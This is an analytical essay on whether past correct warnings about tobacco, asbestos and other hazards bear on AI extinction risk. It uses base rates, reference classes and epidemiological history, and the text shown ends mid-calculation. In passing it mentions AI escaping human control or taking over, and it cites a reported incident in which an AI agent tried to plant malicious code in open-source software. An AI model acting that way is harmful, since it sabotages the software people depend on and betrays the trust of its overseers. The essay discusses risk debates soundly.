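# Correct Warnings of Catastrophe and What They Imply for AI Risk

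## What the argument from correct warnings says

The argument from correct warnings responds to a common reason for doubting that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some AI researchers and company heads warn that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity with no say over its future. Doubters answer that people have predicted technological doom many times and it has not come. Proponents of the argument reply that people also warned, correctly, about cigarettes, leaded gasoline and a warming climate, and that governments and companies dismissed those warnings for years.

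A warning here is a public claim, made while the matter is still open, that an activity or technology will cause serious harm. It counts as a true warning if later evidence establishes the hazard, whether or not anyone acted in time, and as a false alarm if the hazard turns out to be absent or far smaller than the warner claimed. In those terms the sceptic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

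1. Most past warnings of technological catastrophe were false alarms.
2. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
3. So warnings about AI are probably false alarms too.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made a version of this argument in a 2023 essay for the firm. He wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and that AI has set off the latest. The favourite example is Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass famine. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, from Pessimists Archive, likened him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the magazine Reason called him a "reverse Cassandra", after the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody believed, in *Population Doomster and False Prophet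 of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), cites earlier cases, beginning with statesmen after the First World War who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. It also cites Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war.

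Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, adds *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer simulation to project environmental collapse, and sees the same false rigour in AI forecasters' charts. He also calls AI doom scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what the scenarios describe. This weakens his own comparison with Ehrlich, since nobody was raising money to bring about the famines Ehrlich predicted.

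Few of these writers rely on the bare inference alone. Andreessen grants that a panic does not show there is nothing to fear, and Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) allows that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Both also offer an explanation of why people believe in doom. Andreessen compares the AI risk movement to the apocalyptic cults of Western history, and Palladium's essayist thinks the public's appetite for technological apocalypse far exceeds the supply. If people would expect catastrophe whether or not one was coming, then their expecting it is no evidence that one is. This seems a better argument than the list of failures, though it doesn't address the warners' actual reasons.

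Scott Alexander's blog post *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) challenges the inference that fears about AI are wrong because some past fears were wrong. The title refers to a thread about rulers who once feared coffee. Alexander first replies that other past fears came true, and asks how anyone knows that AI is not like those cases. He then looks for a reading of the sceptic's argument that holds up.

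If the coffee story is meant to prove that warnings can fail, it refutes only people who are certain of disaster, and few are. If it is meant as a reminder of many false panics, Alexander says the person offering it must show that false panics outnumber the hazards people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin. He doubts that anyone has done the count or could. If the story is meant as a sample from history, its value depends on how the speaker found it. A listener would learn a little from an example drawn at random, but learns almost nothing from one that someone went looking for, since anyone can find one.

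The reply fails the same tests, as Alexander admits about an example he had once liked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford ruled out nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one. One great physicist's mistake does not show that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible, just as mistaken fears about coffee do not show that it is safe. Tobacco, lead and global warming are also examples that someone picked to support a point.

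The reply has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the historical record gives no grounds for dismissing AI warnings without considering them. Some past warnings were true and some were false, and people dismissed both kinds, so one has to look at the evidence about AI itself. The strong form is that AI warnings resemble the true ones and are therefore probably true. This has the same structure as the sceptic's argument, but its first premise lists different past warnings.

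Most people who cite the precedents need only the weak form of the argument. Bill McKibben, who published an early book on global warming in 1989, signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a hostile piece in the newsletter The Dossier, quotes him as explaining that after the failure to heed climate warnings, it would be smart "to actually think this one through." In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Thomas Midgley and Ronald Fisher. Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe, and Fisher was a statistician whose work helped cigarette makers contest the link with lung cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares use the two men to explain how clever people could build something lethal, but rely on other arguments for their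 claim that superintelligence is lethal.

A column in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), comes closer to the strong form. Its author, who worked in counterterrorism, compares recent incidents, including an AI agent's attempt to plant malicious code in open-source software, with the signs that officials missed before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Like all such comparisons, this one is weakened by hindsight. Investigators could tell which signs had mattered because the attacks had happened, and later accounts left out the signs that led nowhere.

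### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning may be true or false, and people may act on it or not, which makes four combinations.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** | Averted harm: the damage never comes, or stays small | Ignored warning: the damage comes |
| **False alarm** | Wasted effort; if a government acted, a regulatory false positive | Nothing happens, and most people forget |

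Only an ignored warning ends in visible disaster. After the other three, the world looks much the same, so a list of predicted disasters that never happened can easily include ones that people averted. The ozone layer is the standard example. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) reports that scientists first predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, would deplete the ozone high in the atmosphere, that measurements over Antarctica then showed the loss in 1985, and that governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten complained that people who reject climate science now cite ozone as a time when the experts were wrong.

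The excuse is also open to abuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say that the warning worked. Telling averted harm from a false alarm requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as damage that began before anyone acted, or damage in places where nobody did. This can be hard to judge, as with the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, firms and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little broke. Another reader at Astral Codex Ten had expected trouble at least in the quarter of the economy that, by that reader's estimate, had done nothing to prepare, and was surprised when it got through as well, which suggests a false alarm. A third reader wondered whether those firms ran standard software that the vendors had already repaired, in which case the repairs did avert harm.

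Warners can also take credit for an averted disaster only if their warning allowed for that outcome, as "if we go on like this, we will be harmed" does. Morgenthau and Ehrlich cannot, because their warnings were of the "nothing can be done" kind. Ehrlich's book opened by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. But the failure of Morgenthau's prophecy does not show that nuclear weapons were harmless, and Mueller himself quotes with approval a newspaper editorial that argues that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If a disaster has not happened because people restrained the technology, its absence is poor evidence that the technology was safe.

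Mueller has a fair complaint about forecasts given as probabilities. People who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at 10 percent can say in ten years, if everyone is still here, that they were 90 percent right. A decade without extinction would hardly test their forecast, because a test takes many forecasts at the same odds, and nobody can collect those for extinction.

Extinction also distorts the record. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that people can look back only on predictions of extinction that failed, because a correct one would leave nobody to look back. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow. It makes humanity's survival so far less reassuring, but it does much less to explain the other failed predictions on the sceptic's list. Mueller's statesmen expected the next war to end European civilization, which survived the war that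 came in 1939. That collapse would have left plenty of witnesses, as would Ehrlich's famines, so the failure of both forecasts is real evidence about how reliable such warnings are.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A small example with fictional figures shows what each side would have to establish. Suppose that historians collect 100 past warnings by experts, without regard to how they turned out, and find that 20 were true and 80 were false alarms. These warnings form a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The share that turned out true, 20%, is the base rate. Someone who knows only that a new warning belongs to this class should give it a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4.

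Usually one knows more. Suppose that researchers had already measured some injuries when the warners spoke in 12 of the 20 true cases, and in 16 of the 80 false alarms. The feature then appears in 60% of true warnings and 20% of false alarms. Its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears among true warnings than among false alarms, is 60/20 = 3. To take account of the feature, multiply the odds by the ratio:

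(1 to 4) × 3 = 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

A direct count agrees: 28 warnings have the feature, and 12 of them were true.

Suppose officials dismissed 15 of the 20 true warnings and 60 of the 80 false ones. That is 75% of each group, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This illustrates the weak form of the reply, that if people dismiss true and false warnings about equally often, their dismissal of AI warnings is no evidence either way. The strong form depends on features with ratios well above 1, and calculating those ratios requires both a list of true warnings for the numerator and a list of failed prophecies for the denominator.

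The base rate matters as much as the ratio. A feature with a ratio of 3 would raise the probability that a warning is true to about 6% if 2 of the 100 warnings had been true, and to 75% if 50 had been. How low a probability has to be before people may ignore it depends on the stakes. A 6% chance of extinction calls for a different response than a 6% chance of a poor coffee harvest. So even a person who accepts the sceptic's first premise may have reason to take a warning seriously.

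### Whether AI has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step for AI. Their model of a good estimate is car insurance, where an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and refines the group by age or type of car. Such estimates are only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past cases and the one that will produce the new case. That similarity is nearly perfect for coin tosses, good enough for car insurers to run a business on, and much weaker for political upheavals. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends the practice even for upheavals. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, might belong with failed negotiations or with forced currency conversions.

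Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability. They call the difference from other forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind", so they do not claim that other events have perfect reference classes. Other writers have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that past disasters and breakthroughs can offer qualitative lessons. They object to numerical probability estimates, above all when governments use them to justify costly restrictions.

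If they are right, their point weakens both the sceptic's induction and the strong form of the reply, since a list of failed prophecies is also a reference class. The weak form is unaffected because it doesn't derive a probability from past cases. The remaining dispute is about who has to produce evidence before governments act.

This objection has a partial answer. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss classes of events, and human extinction has never happened. The argument from correct warnings compares warnings instead, and there have been many of those. The relevant process is then how experts come to believe in a hazard and how others receive them, which may be similar for lead, ozone and AI even though the hazards are not. The process may also differ, since a doctor who reports sick workers and a theorist who reasons about machines that do not yet exist form their beliefs in different ways and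 may not be right equally often.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes to estimate the risk from AI, and the estimates vary widely with the class chosen. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental tasks; the paper considers a superhuman version.) The average risk is about 0.005% over fifty years when it is based on threats with an existing estimate of the chance of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons. The average is 6.7%, more than a thousand times as high, when it is based on what happened to other species after a more capable one arrived.

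One of his classes, past inventions that seemed threatening, is close to the sceptic's own. None of them caused human extinction, so a plain count would give a probability of zero. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard statistical assumption that leaves some room for events nobody has seen yet. With no extinctions among *n* inventions, that prior gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. Ten threatening inventions yield about 4.5%, and eighty yield about 0.6%. As he acknowledges, the answer depends on the prior and on how many inventions the analyst chooses to count as threatening. Across all the classes, his estimates of extinction from AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

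Critics of the method object to "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits its case. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it defeats the method, since some classes are more plausible than others and people can at least see which class a high or low estimate depends on. He recommends starting with a base rate and then adjusting the odds using specific arguments about AI. That seems to be the most a reference class can do here. The thousandfold spread shows that "most past scares came to nothing" is one choice of comparison among several, though it does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

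### The seven cases

Seven hazards either come up repeatedly in the reply or are difficult tests of it: tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline, the ozone layer, global warming, pandemics and the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander names three of them, Russell contributed the chain reaction, and ozone is the usual example of averted harm. Asbestos belongs here because workers fell ill long before governments banned it, and pandemics because experts have been both right and wrong about them. The cases also differ in the evidence behind the warnings, which matters for AI. Doctors could count patients when they warned about tobacco and asbestos, while the chemists who warned about ozone and the physicists who foresaw the bomb reasoned from theory and experiment before there was any damage to measure. People remember most of these cases because the warnings proved right, so the seven cannot show how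 often such warnings are correct, and any feature they share may be just as common among false alarms.

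## Tobacco and lung cancer

The warning about cigarettes began with an unexplained rise in deaths from lung cancer. Doctors in England and Wales recorded 612 such deaths in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, which was evidence against the view of some doctors that they had merely become better at recognising the disease. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* lists pollution, poison gas from the First World War, the influenza of 1918–19 and tobacco among the causes suspected in the 1920s. Anyone who singled out one of these was largely guessing. The case against tobacco became stronger when researchers began to compare the habits of people who had lung cancer with those of people who did not.

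### Counting smokers among the sick

In 1939 Franz Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of the same ages. Three of the patients and 14 of the healthy men were non-smokers. A second German study, published in 1943, had the same design and also showed that most of the patients smoked. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that researchers in Germany noticed both papers, but that English-language journals seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war. Many of the people who did not respond to this warning at first had never seen it.

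Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a much larger American study in 1950. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other hospital patients of the same ages, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than 20 a day.

A British study followed in September. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, described interviews with 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals. Richard Doll was a doctor and Austin Bradford Hill a statistician. For each patient, their interviewers also questioned someone of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital for something other than cancer. They counted as a smoker anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The results for men were:

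| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 |

Nearly everyone smoked, so a bare comparison of percentages (99.7% against 95.8%) looks unimpressive. The odds are more telling. Among the patients, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. Among the others they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

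(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14

Wynder and Graham's percentages give about 13.

This is a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease (the cases) and finds comparable people who do not (the controls). It cannot show how likely a smoker is to get lung cancer. In the table, 51% of the smokers have it, but only because Doll and Hill chose one control for each patient. With ten controls for each, the share would have been about 9%. The odds ratio would still have been 14, because multiplying both numbers in the bottom row by ten does not change it. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield explained that researchers who use this design avoid having to follow large numbers of healthy people for years, but usually get only relative figures. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks themselves, provided that the controls smoke about as much as the population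 the patients came from.

The ratio of 14 is also imprecise, because only two of the male patients were non-smokers. If there had been four, the ratio would have been 7. The usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 59, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it.

Bias was a more serious worry. Patients with bad lungs might exaggerate how much they had smoked, but those with other respiratory diseases reported smoking no more than other patients without lung cancer. The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder. Doll and Hill tested this on 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have the disease. Their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without lung cancer, but it would have been higher if the interviewers had been inflating the answers.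 With hindsight, the choice of controls probably introduced an error in the opposite direction. Smoking causes many of the other illnesses that put people in hospital, so the controls may have smoked more than the general public, which would make the odds ratio too low.

Heavy smoking was also more common among the patients. Among men who smoked, 26.0% of the patients had 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the same issue of the British Medical Journal, judged smoking the most likely of the suspected causes. So the country's leading medical journal took the warning seriously the day it was published.

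### Following the doctors

The same two researchers then sent British doctors a questionnaire about their habits and followed 40,701 of them. In this kind of study, called a prospective or cohort study, people report their habits before they fall ill, so illness cannot distort their answers. It also yields actual death rates.

The first results appeared in 1954 and agreed with the hospital study. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gave later figures for annual deaths from lung cancer: 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more. The smokers' rates were about 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate. Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reported that, after fifty years, the doctors' records showed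 much greater overall risks than anyone had first suspected. Those who stopped smoking at 60 gained about 3 years of life, and those who stopped at 30 gained about 10.

Official bodies were slower than the journal. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British doctors, declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in a report in March 1962. *Medicine and the Public* quotes Charles Fletcher, one of the doctors behind the report, recalling the press conference. A reporter objected that a heavy smoker of 55 had only a 1 in 23 risk of lung cancer, and the College's president asked the reporter whether he would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in 23. Fletcher remembered the figure as an annual risk, but it must have covered a much longer period, since even the heaviest-smoking doctors died of lung cancer at a rate of about 1 in 440 a year.

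An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the government's senior public health officer, reached the same verdict in January 1964, when it had dozens of studies to draw on. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies, and a death rate among smokers 10.8 times that of non-smokers in seven cohort studies. The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no excess deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily as a group. The company had compared them with the general public but had not recorded which of them smoked. The public includes people too ill to hold a job, so workers tend to look healthier by comparison, whether or not they smoke.

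### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

No study of this kind can rule out every other difference between smokers and non-smokers. To do that, researchers would have to assign people to smoke at random, which would be unethical. Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to develop the theory of such experiments, pressed this point in letters to journals from 1957 and collected them in a pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959). He agreed that the early results had justified further research but denied that they had settled anything, and he feared that a "catastrophic and complacent howler" would discredit statistics.

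Fisher proposed two other explanations. One was that the early stages of cancer irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke. This is hard to believe, since patients had typically started smoking 20 to 50 years before they fell ill. The other was that some people inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. Fisher produced evidence that the taste for cigarettes is inherited. In German data, 24% of identical twin pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, against 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data in which 23 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth had similar smoking habits, about the same proportion as among pairs brought up together.

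Fisher also emphasized an odd result in the hospital study. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, smokers who inhale should get it more often, yet 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers in the control group. Fisher asked why the researchers had not announced that inhaling prevents the disease. Doll and Hill had reported the result and called it anomalous. The difference disappeared when they used a wider group of controls, but Fisher's objection was still fair, because their theory predicted that inhaling would be more common among the patients.

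He also made a weaker argument, noting that lung cancer was rising faster in men even though, over fifty years, women had taken up smoking in large numbers and men's smoking had hardly grown. Latency, the delay between exposure to a hazard and the resulting harm, explains this. Most women old enough to get lung cancer in 1950 had never smoked or had only recently begun.

The most important reply to the genetic theory came in 1959 from Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*. They asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have X and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. The risk for smokers, relative to non-smokers, is then:

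(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1))

If X is more common among smokers, this fraction is smaller than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *r* is. So to explain a ninefold risk among smokers, X must be at least nine times as common among them as among non-smokers. This rules out a trait that a fifth of non-smokers have, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. The fraction also can't exceed *r*, so X must raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. These are minimum requirements. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had X, and X tripled the risk, smokers would get lung cancer only 2.3 times as often as non-smokers.

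*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes the hardest objection Cornfield's group faced as the possibility that a hidden factor explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. The group used figures showing a ninefold risk for smokers and a sixtyfold risk for heavy smokers, and nobody could name a factor that came close to explaining increases that large. They could not prove that no such factor existed, but they showed how strong it would have to be.

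Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 of the kind Fisher had imagined, which affect both how people smoke and their chance of lung cancer. But according to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026), among people who smoke the same amount, the odds of lung cancer are only about 1.7 times as high for those with two copies of the risky variant as for those with none. A factor that weak could not produce a ninefold difference even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did.

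*Causation, mediation and explanation* offers a simpler refutation, that lung cancer rose too fast for genes to be responsible. Fisher had anticipated this and said his theory was never meant to explain the rise, which might have a separate cause. His position is consistent, but it requires two unknown causes, whereas smoking explains much of both the rise and the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers.

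Cornfield's group answered other objections by comparing how probable each theory made the observed data, much like the likelihood ratios in the example of the 100 warnings. One critic suggested that unusually healthy non-smokers had joined the cohort studies. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over the years as the effect of selection wore off, but for lung cancer it widened.

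### Hill's nine viewpoints

In January 1965 Hill gave a lecture on how to decide whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. He listed nine aspects, with smoking as his main example. He used other diseases for temporality, plausibility and analogy, so the table's rows for those three draw on the 1950 hospital study and on his remarks about chimney sweeps.

| Viewpoint | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
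|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much commoner is the disease among exposed people? | Smokers died of it at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, heavy smokers at 20 to 30 times |
| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods agree? | The Surgeon General's committee found the link in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease in particular? | Smokers' deaths from other causes were up by perhaps 10 to 50%, from lung cancer by 900 to 1,000% |
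| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Patients had smoked for decades before they fell ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | The death rate rose in a straight line with cigarettes smoked per day |
| Plausibility | Does biology suggest a mechanism? | Only weakly in 1950, when arsenic was the one carcinogen that chemists had found in smoke |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the other known facts? | Lung cancer rose as smoking did, and was commoner in men; smoke contained substances that gave animals skin cancer |
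| Experiment | Does less exposure bring less disease? | Doctors who stopped smoking lived longer than those who carried on |
| Analogy | Has something similar done harm before? | Chimney sweeps, who worked in soot, had very high rates of cancer of the scrotum |

Hill put strength of association first, for the same reason as Cornfield. Smokers also died more often of coronary thrombosis, but at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. He could easily imagine diet or lack of exercise explaining part of that difference, but not an unnoticed habit explaining a ninefold excess of lung cancer deaths. He gave less weight to plausibility because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. For example, a nineteenth-century essayist thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on vermin, which are now known to carry it.

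Hill thought that none of his nine viewpoints was essential and that none could settle whether an association was causal, but epidemiologists have taught them as a checklist. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* objects that nobody has supplied a rule for deciding when each item is met or for drawing a conclusion from the completed list. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* adds that some of the viewpoints involve so many assumptions about other causes that they may be of little help. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes the viewpoints as a list that researchers still use daily, together or singly.

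Specificity has held up worst. *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), a World Health Organization fact sheet, links tobacco to more than 20 types of cancer, as well as heart and lung disease. In 1950, smoking seemed to be associated only with lung cancer, and this seemed to support the warning. Temporality has held up best, since a cause can't follow its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a review from August 2026, wrongly says that Hill made it the one essential condition.

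That review uses the viewpoints alongside newer methods, including the E-value, which extends Cornfield's argument. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) defines the E-value as the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both the exposure and the disease to explain away a result. For a relative risk *R* the formula is *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), so a ninefold risk has an E-value of about 17.5. Most of the nine viewpoints have no such formula, and they require a record of people already harmed, so they are awkward to apply to a warning about AI.

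Hill ended by arguing, in a passage his readers have mostly overlooked, that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, whatever depends on the answer, but that people who must decide what to do may reasonably ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. He would require only slight evidence to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong, and fair evidence to change an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked, or give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they enjoyed.

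So the evidence against smoking had to meet the highest of his standards, and he thought it could do so even if some critics went unanswered. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what they already know or to put off the action it calls for. His examples vary the cost of acting more than the size of the harm, but the same reasoning applies to both. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the hazard is real.

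### The industry's campaign

By the end of 1953 experimenters had produced tumours on mice with tar from cigarette smoke, and newspapers had reported the results. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its co-founder, John W. Hill, designed a Tobacco Industry Research Committee for them. They announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The companies said there that no proof existed that cigarettes caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful to health, and that they would pay for research.

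The tobacco companies did pay for research. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (1960), Clarence Cook Little, the committee's scientific director, put the grants at about $3.5 million over six years. The money went to independent scientists, which was not improper in itself, and some of the work was no doubt good. But the companies could describe the question as open as long as research continued, and there would always be more cancer research to do. A campaign by an interested party to make strong evidence look uncertain is known as manufactured doubt, and makers of other hazardous products used the same tactics.

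Outsiders can find it hard to tell manufactured doubt from honest doubt. Cigarette makers welcomed Fisher's arguments, but those arguments were specific enough for other people to test, and Cornfield's group showed what would have to be true for him to be right. The industry demanded proof but set no threshold for what would count as proof. Cornfield and his co-authors wrote that if the same evidence had concerned a new substance without "a large industry, skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it, people would generally have regarded the danger as beyond dispute.

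The companies founded a second body, the Tobacco Institute, in 1958 to handle publicity and lobbying. They went on to deny that nicotine was addictive because, according to an internal Institute memo quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, they could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was an addict. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". A year later it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in a civil case that the companies had broken the racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking for more than fifty years.

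Some people ignored the warning about tobacco for longer than others. The British Medical Journal took it up at once, official committees on both sides of the Atlantic had accepted it by 1964, and Congress required warning labels in 1965. Smokers took decades to respond. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950 and less than 30% did by the time Doll died in 2005. Because the disease has a latency of 20 to 50 years, each year of delay added deaths decades later, and these deaths are still occurring. WHO estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke.

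## Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, officially warned about asbestos in 1898, half a century before the hospital studies of smoking. Asbestos is the trade name for several minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres. The fibres resist heat and acid, and mills can spin them into cloth. Miners began digging the most common type, chrysotile or white asbestos, in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Deane listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that plainly endangered their workers. She reported that doctors had blamed the work for injuries to lungs and bronchial tubes. A government medical inspector had also examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged, glass-like particles.

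The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of case histories of hazards that had all become well known, treats this as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. Deane also saw why the danger would be hard to prove. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has a few old workers who seem to thrive on it, because they are the ones who survived. Only a comparison of death rates would be convincing, and inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to make one even for a single factory. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored her report and two similar ones from women inspectors in 1909 and 1910, though nobody had refuted them.

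In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years, ten of them in a carding room, where machines comb out the fibres. The patient told him that ten people had worked in that room when he joined it and that he was the only one still alive. The others had died at about thirty. After the man died, a post-mortem found lung scarring that tuberculosis had not caused. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) also reports asbestos particles in the tissue.

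Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases. He said that he had only the patient's word for the other deaths. He also relied on hearsay when he told the committee that the disease was now less likely, because "one hears" that considerable trouble was being taken to keep down the dust. The committee left asbestos off its list, and nobody traced the dead workers. In the same year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills. A British survey of 40 workers in 1910–11 found no serious hazard. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they judged the risk too high.

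### The survey of 1928–29

The British government changed its mind about asbestos because of one patient. In February 1928 its factory inspectors learned of an asbestos worker in hospital with badly scarred lungs, and could find no tuberculosis or exposure to other dust that would explain the scarring. According to *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930), the inspectors' department had until then known of only two deaths that experts attributed at least partly to asbestos. These were Murray's patient and Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in Rochdale, in the north of England. Kershaw died in 1924 with tuberculosis as well as scarring, so the cause was open to argument, but her local doctor was seeing 10 to 12 such cases a year.

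Some reasons for the delay were more innocent than neglect. *Too little too late*, a history of the regulations that followed, notes that medical research on dust had concentrated on free silica, which causes a similar disease in miners and quarrymen. It also quotes the 1928 report of Bridge, the Senior Medical Inspector of Factories, who argued that earlier orders to enclose or ventilate dusty machines must have reduced the number of cases.

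Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 374 of them and excluded 11 whose signs of lung damage might have come from earlier jobs in quarries or mines. Of the remaining 363, 95 (26%) had fibrosis, the slow growth of scar tissue between the air cells of the lung. The disease became known as asbestosis.

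| Years employed | Examined | With fibrosis | Share | Workers in several factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% | 483 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% | 200 |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% | 51 |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% | 24 |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% | 17 |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% | 775 |

Merewether had deliberately picked long-serving workers, because there were so few of them, so 26% overstates how common the disease was in the workforce. The last column allows a correction. Applying the share for each length of service to the 775 workers gives:

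(200 × 0.255 + 51 × 0.321 + 24 × 0.536 + 17 × 0.810) / 775 ≈ 12%

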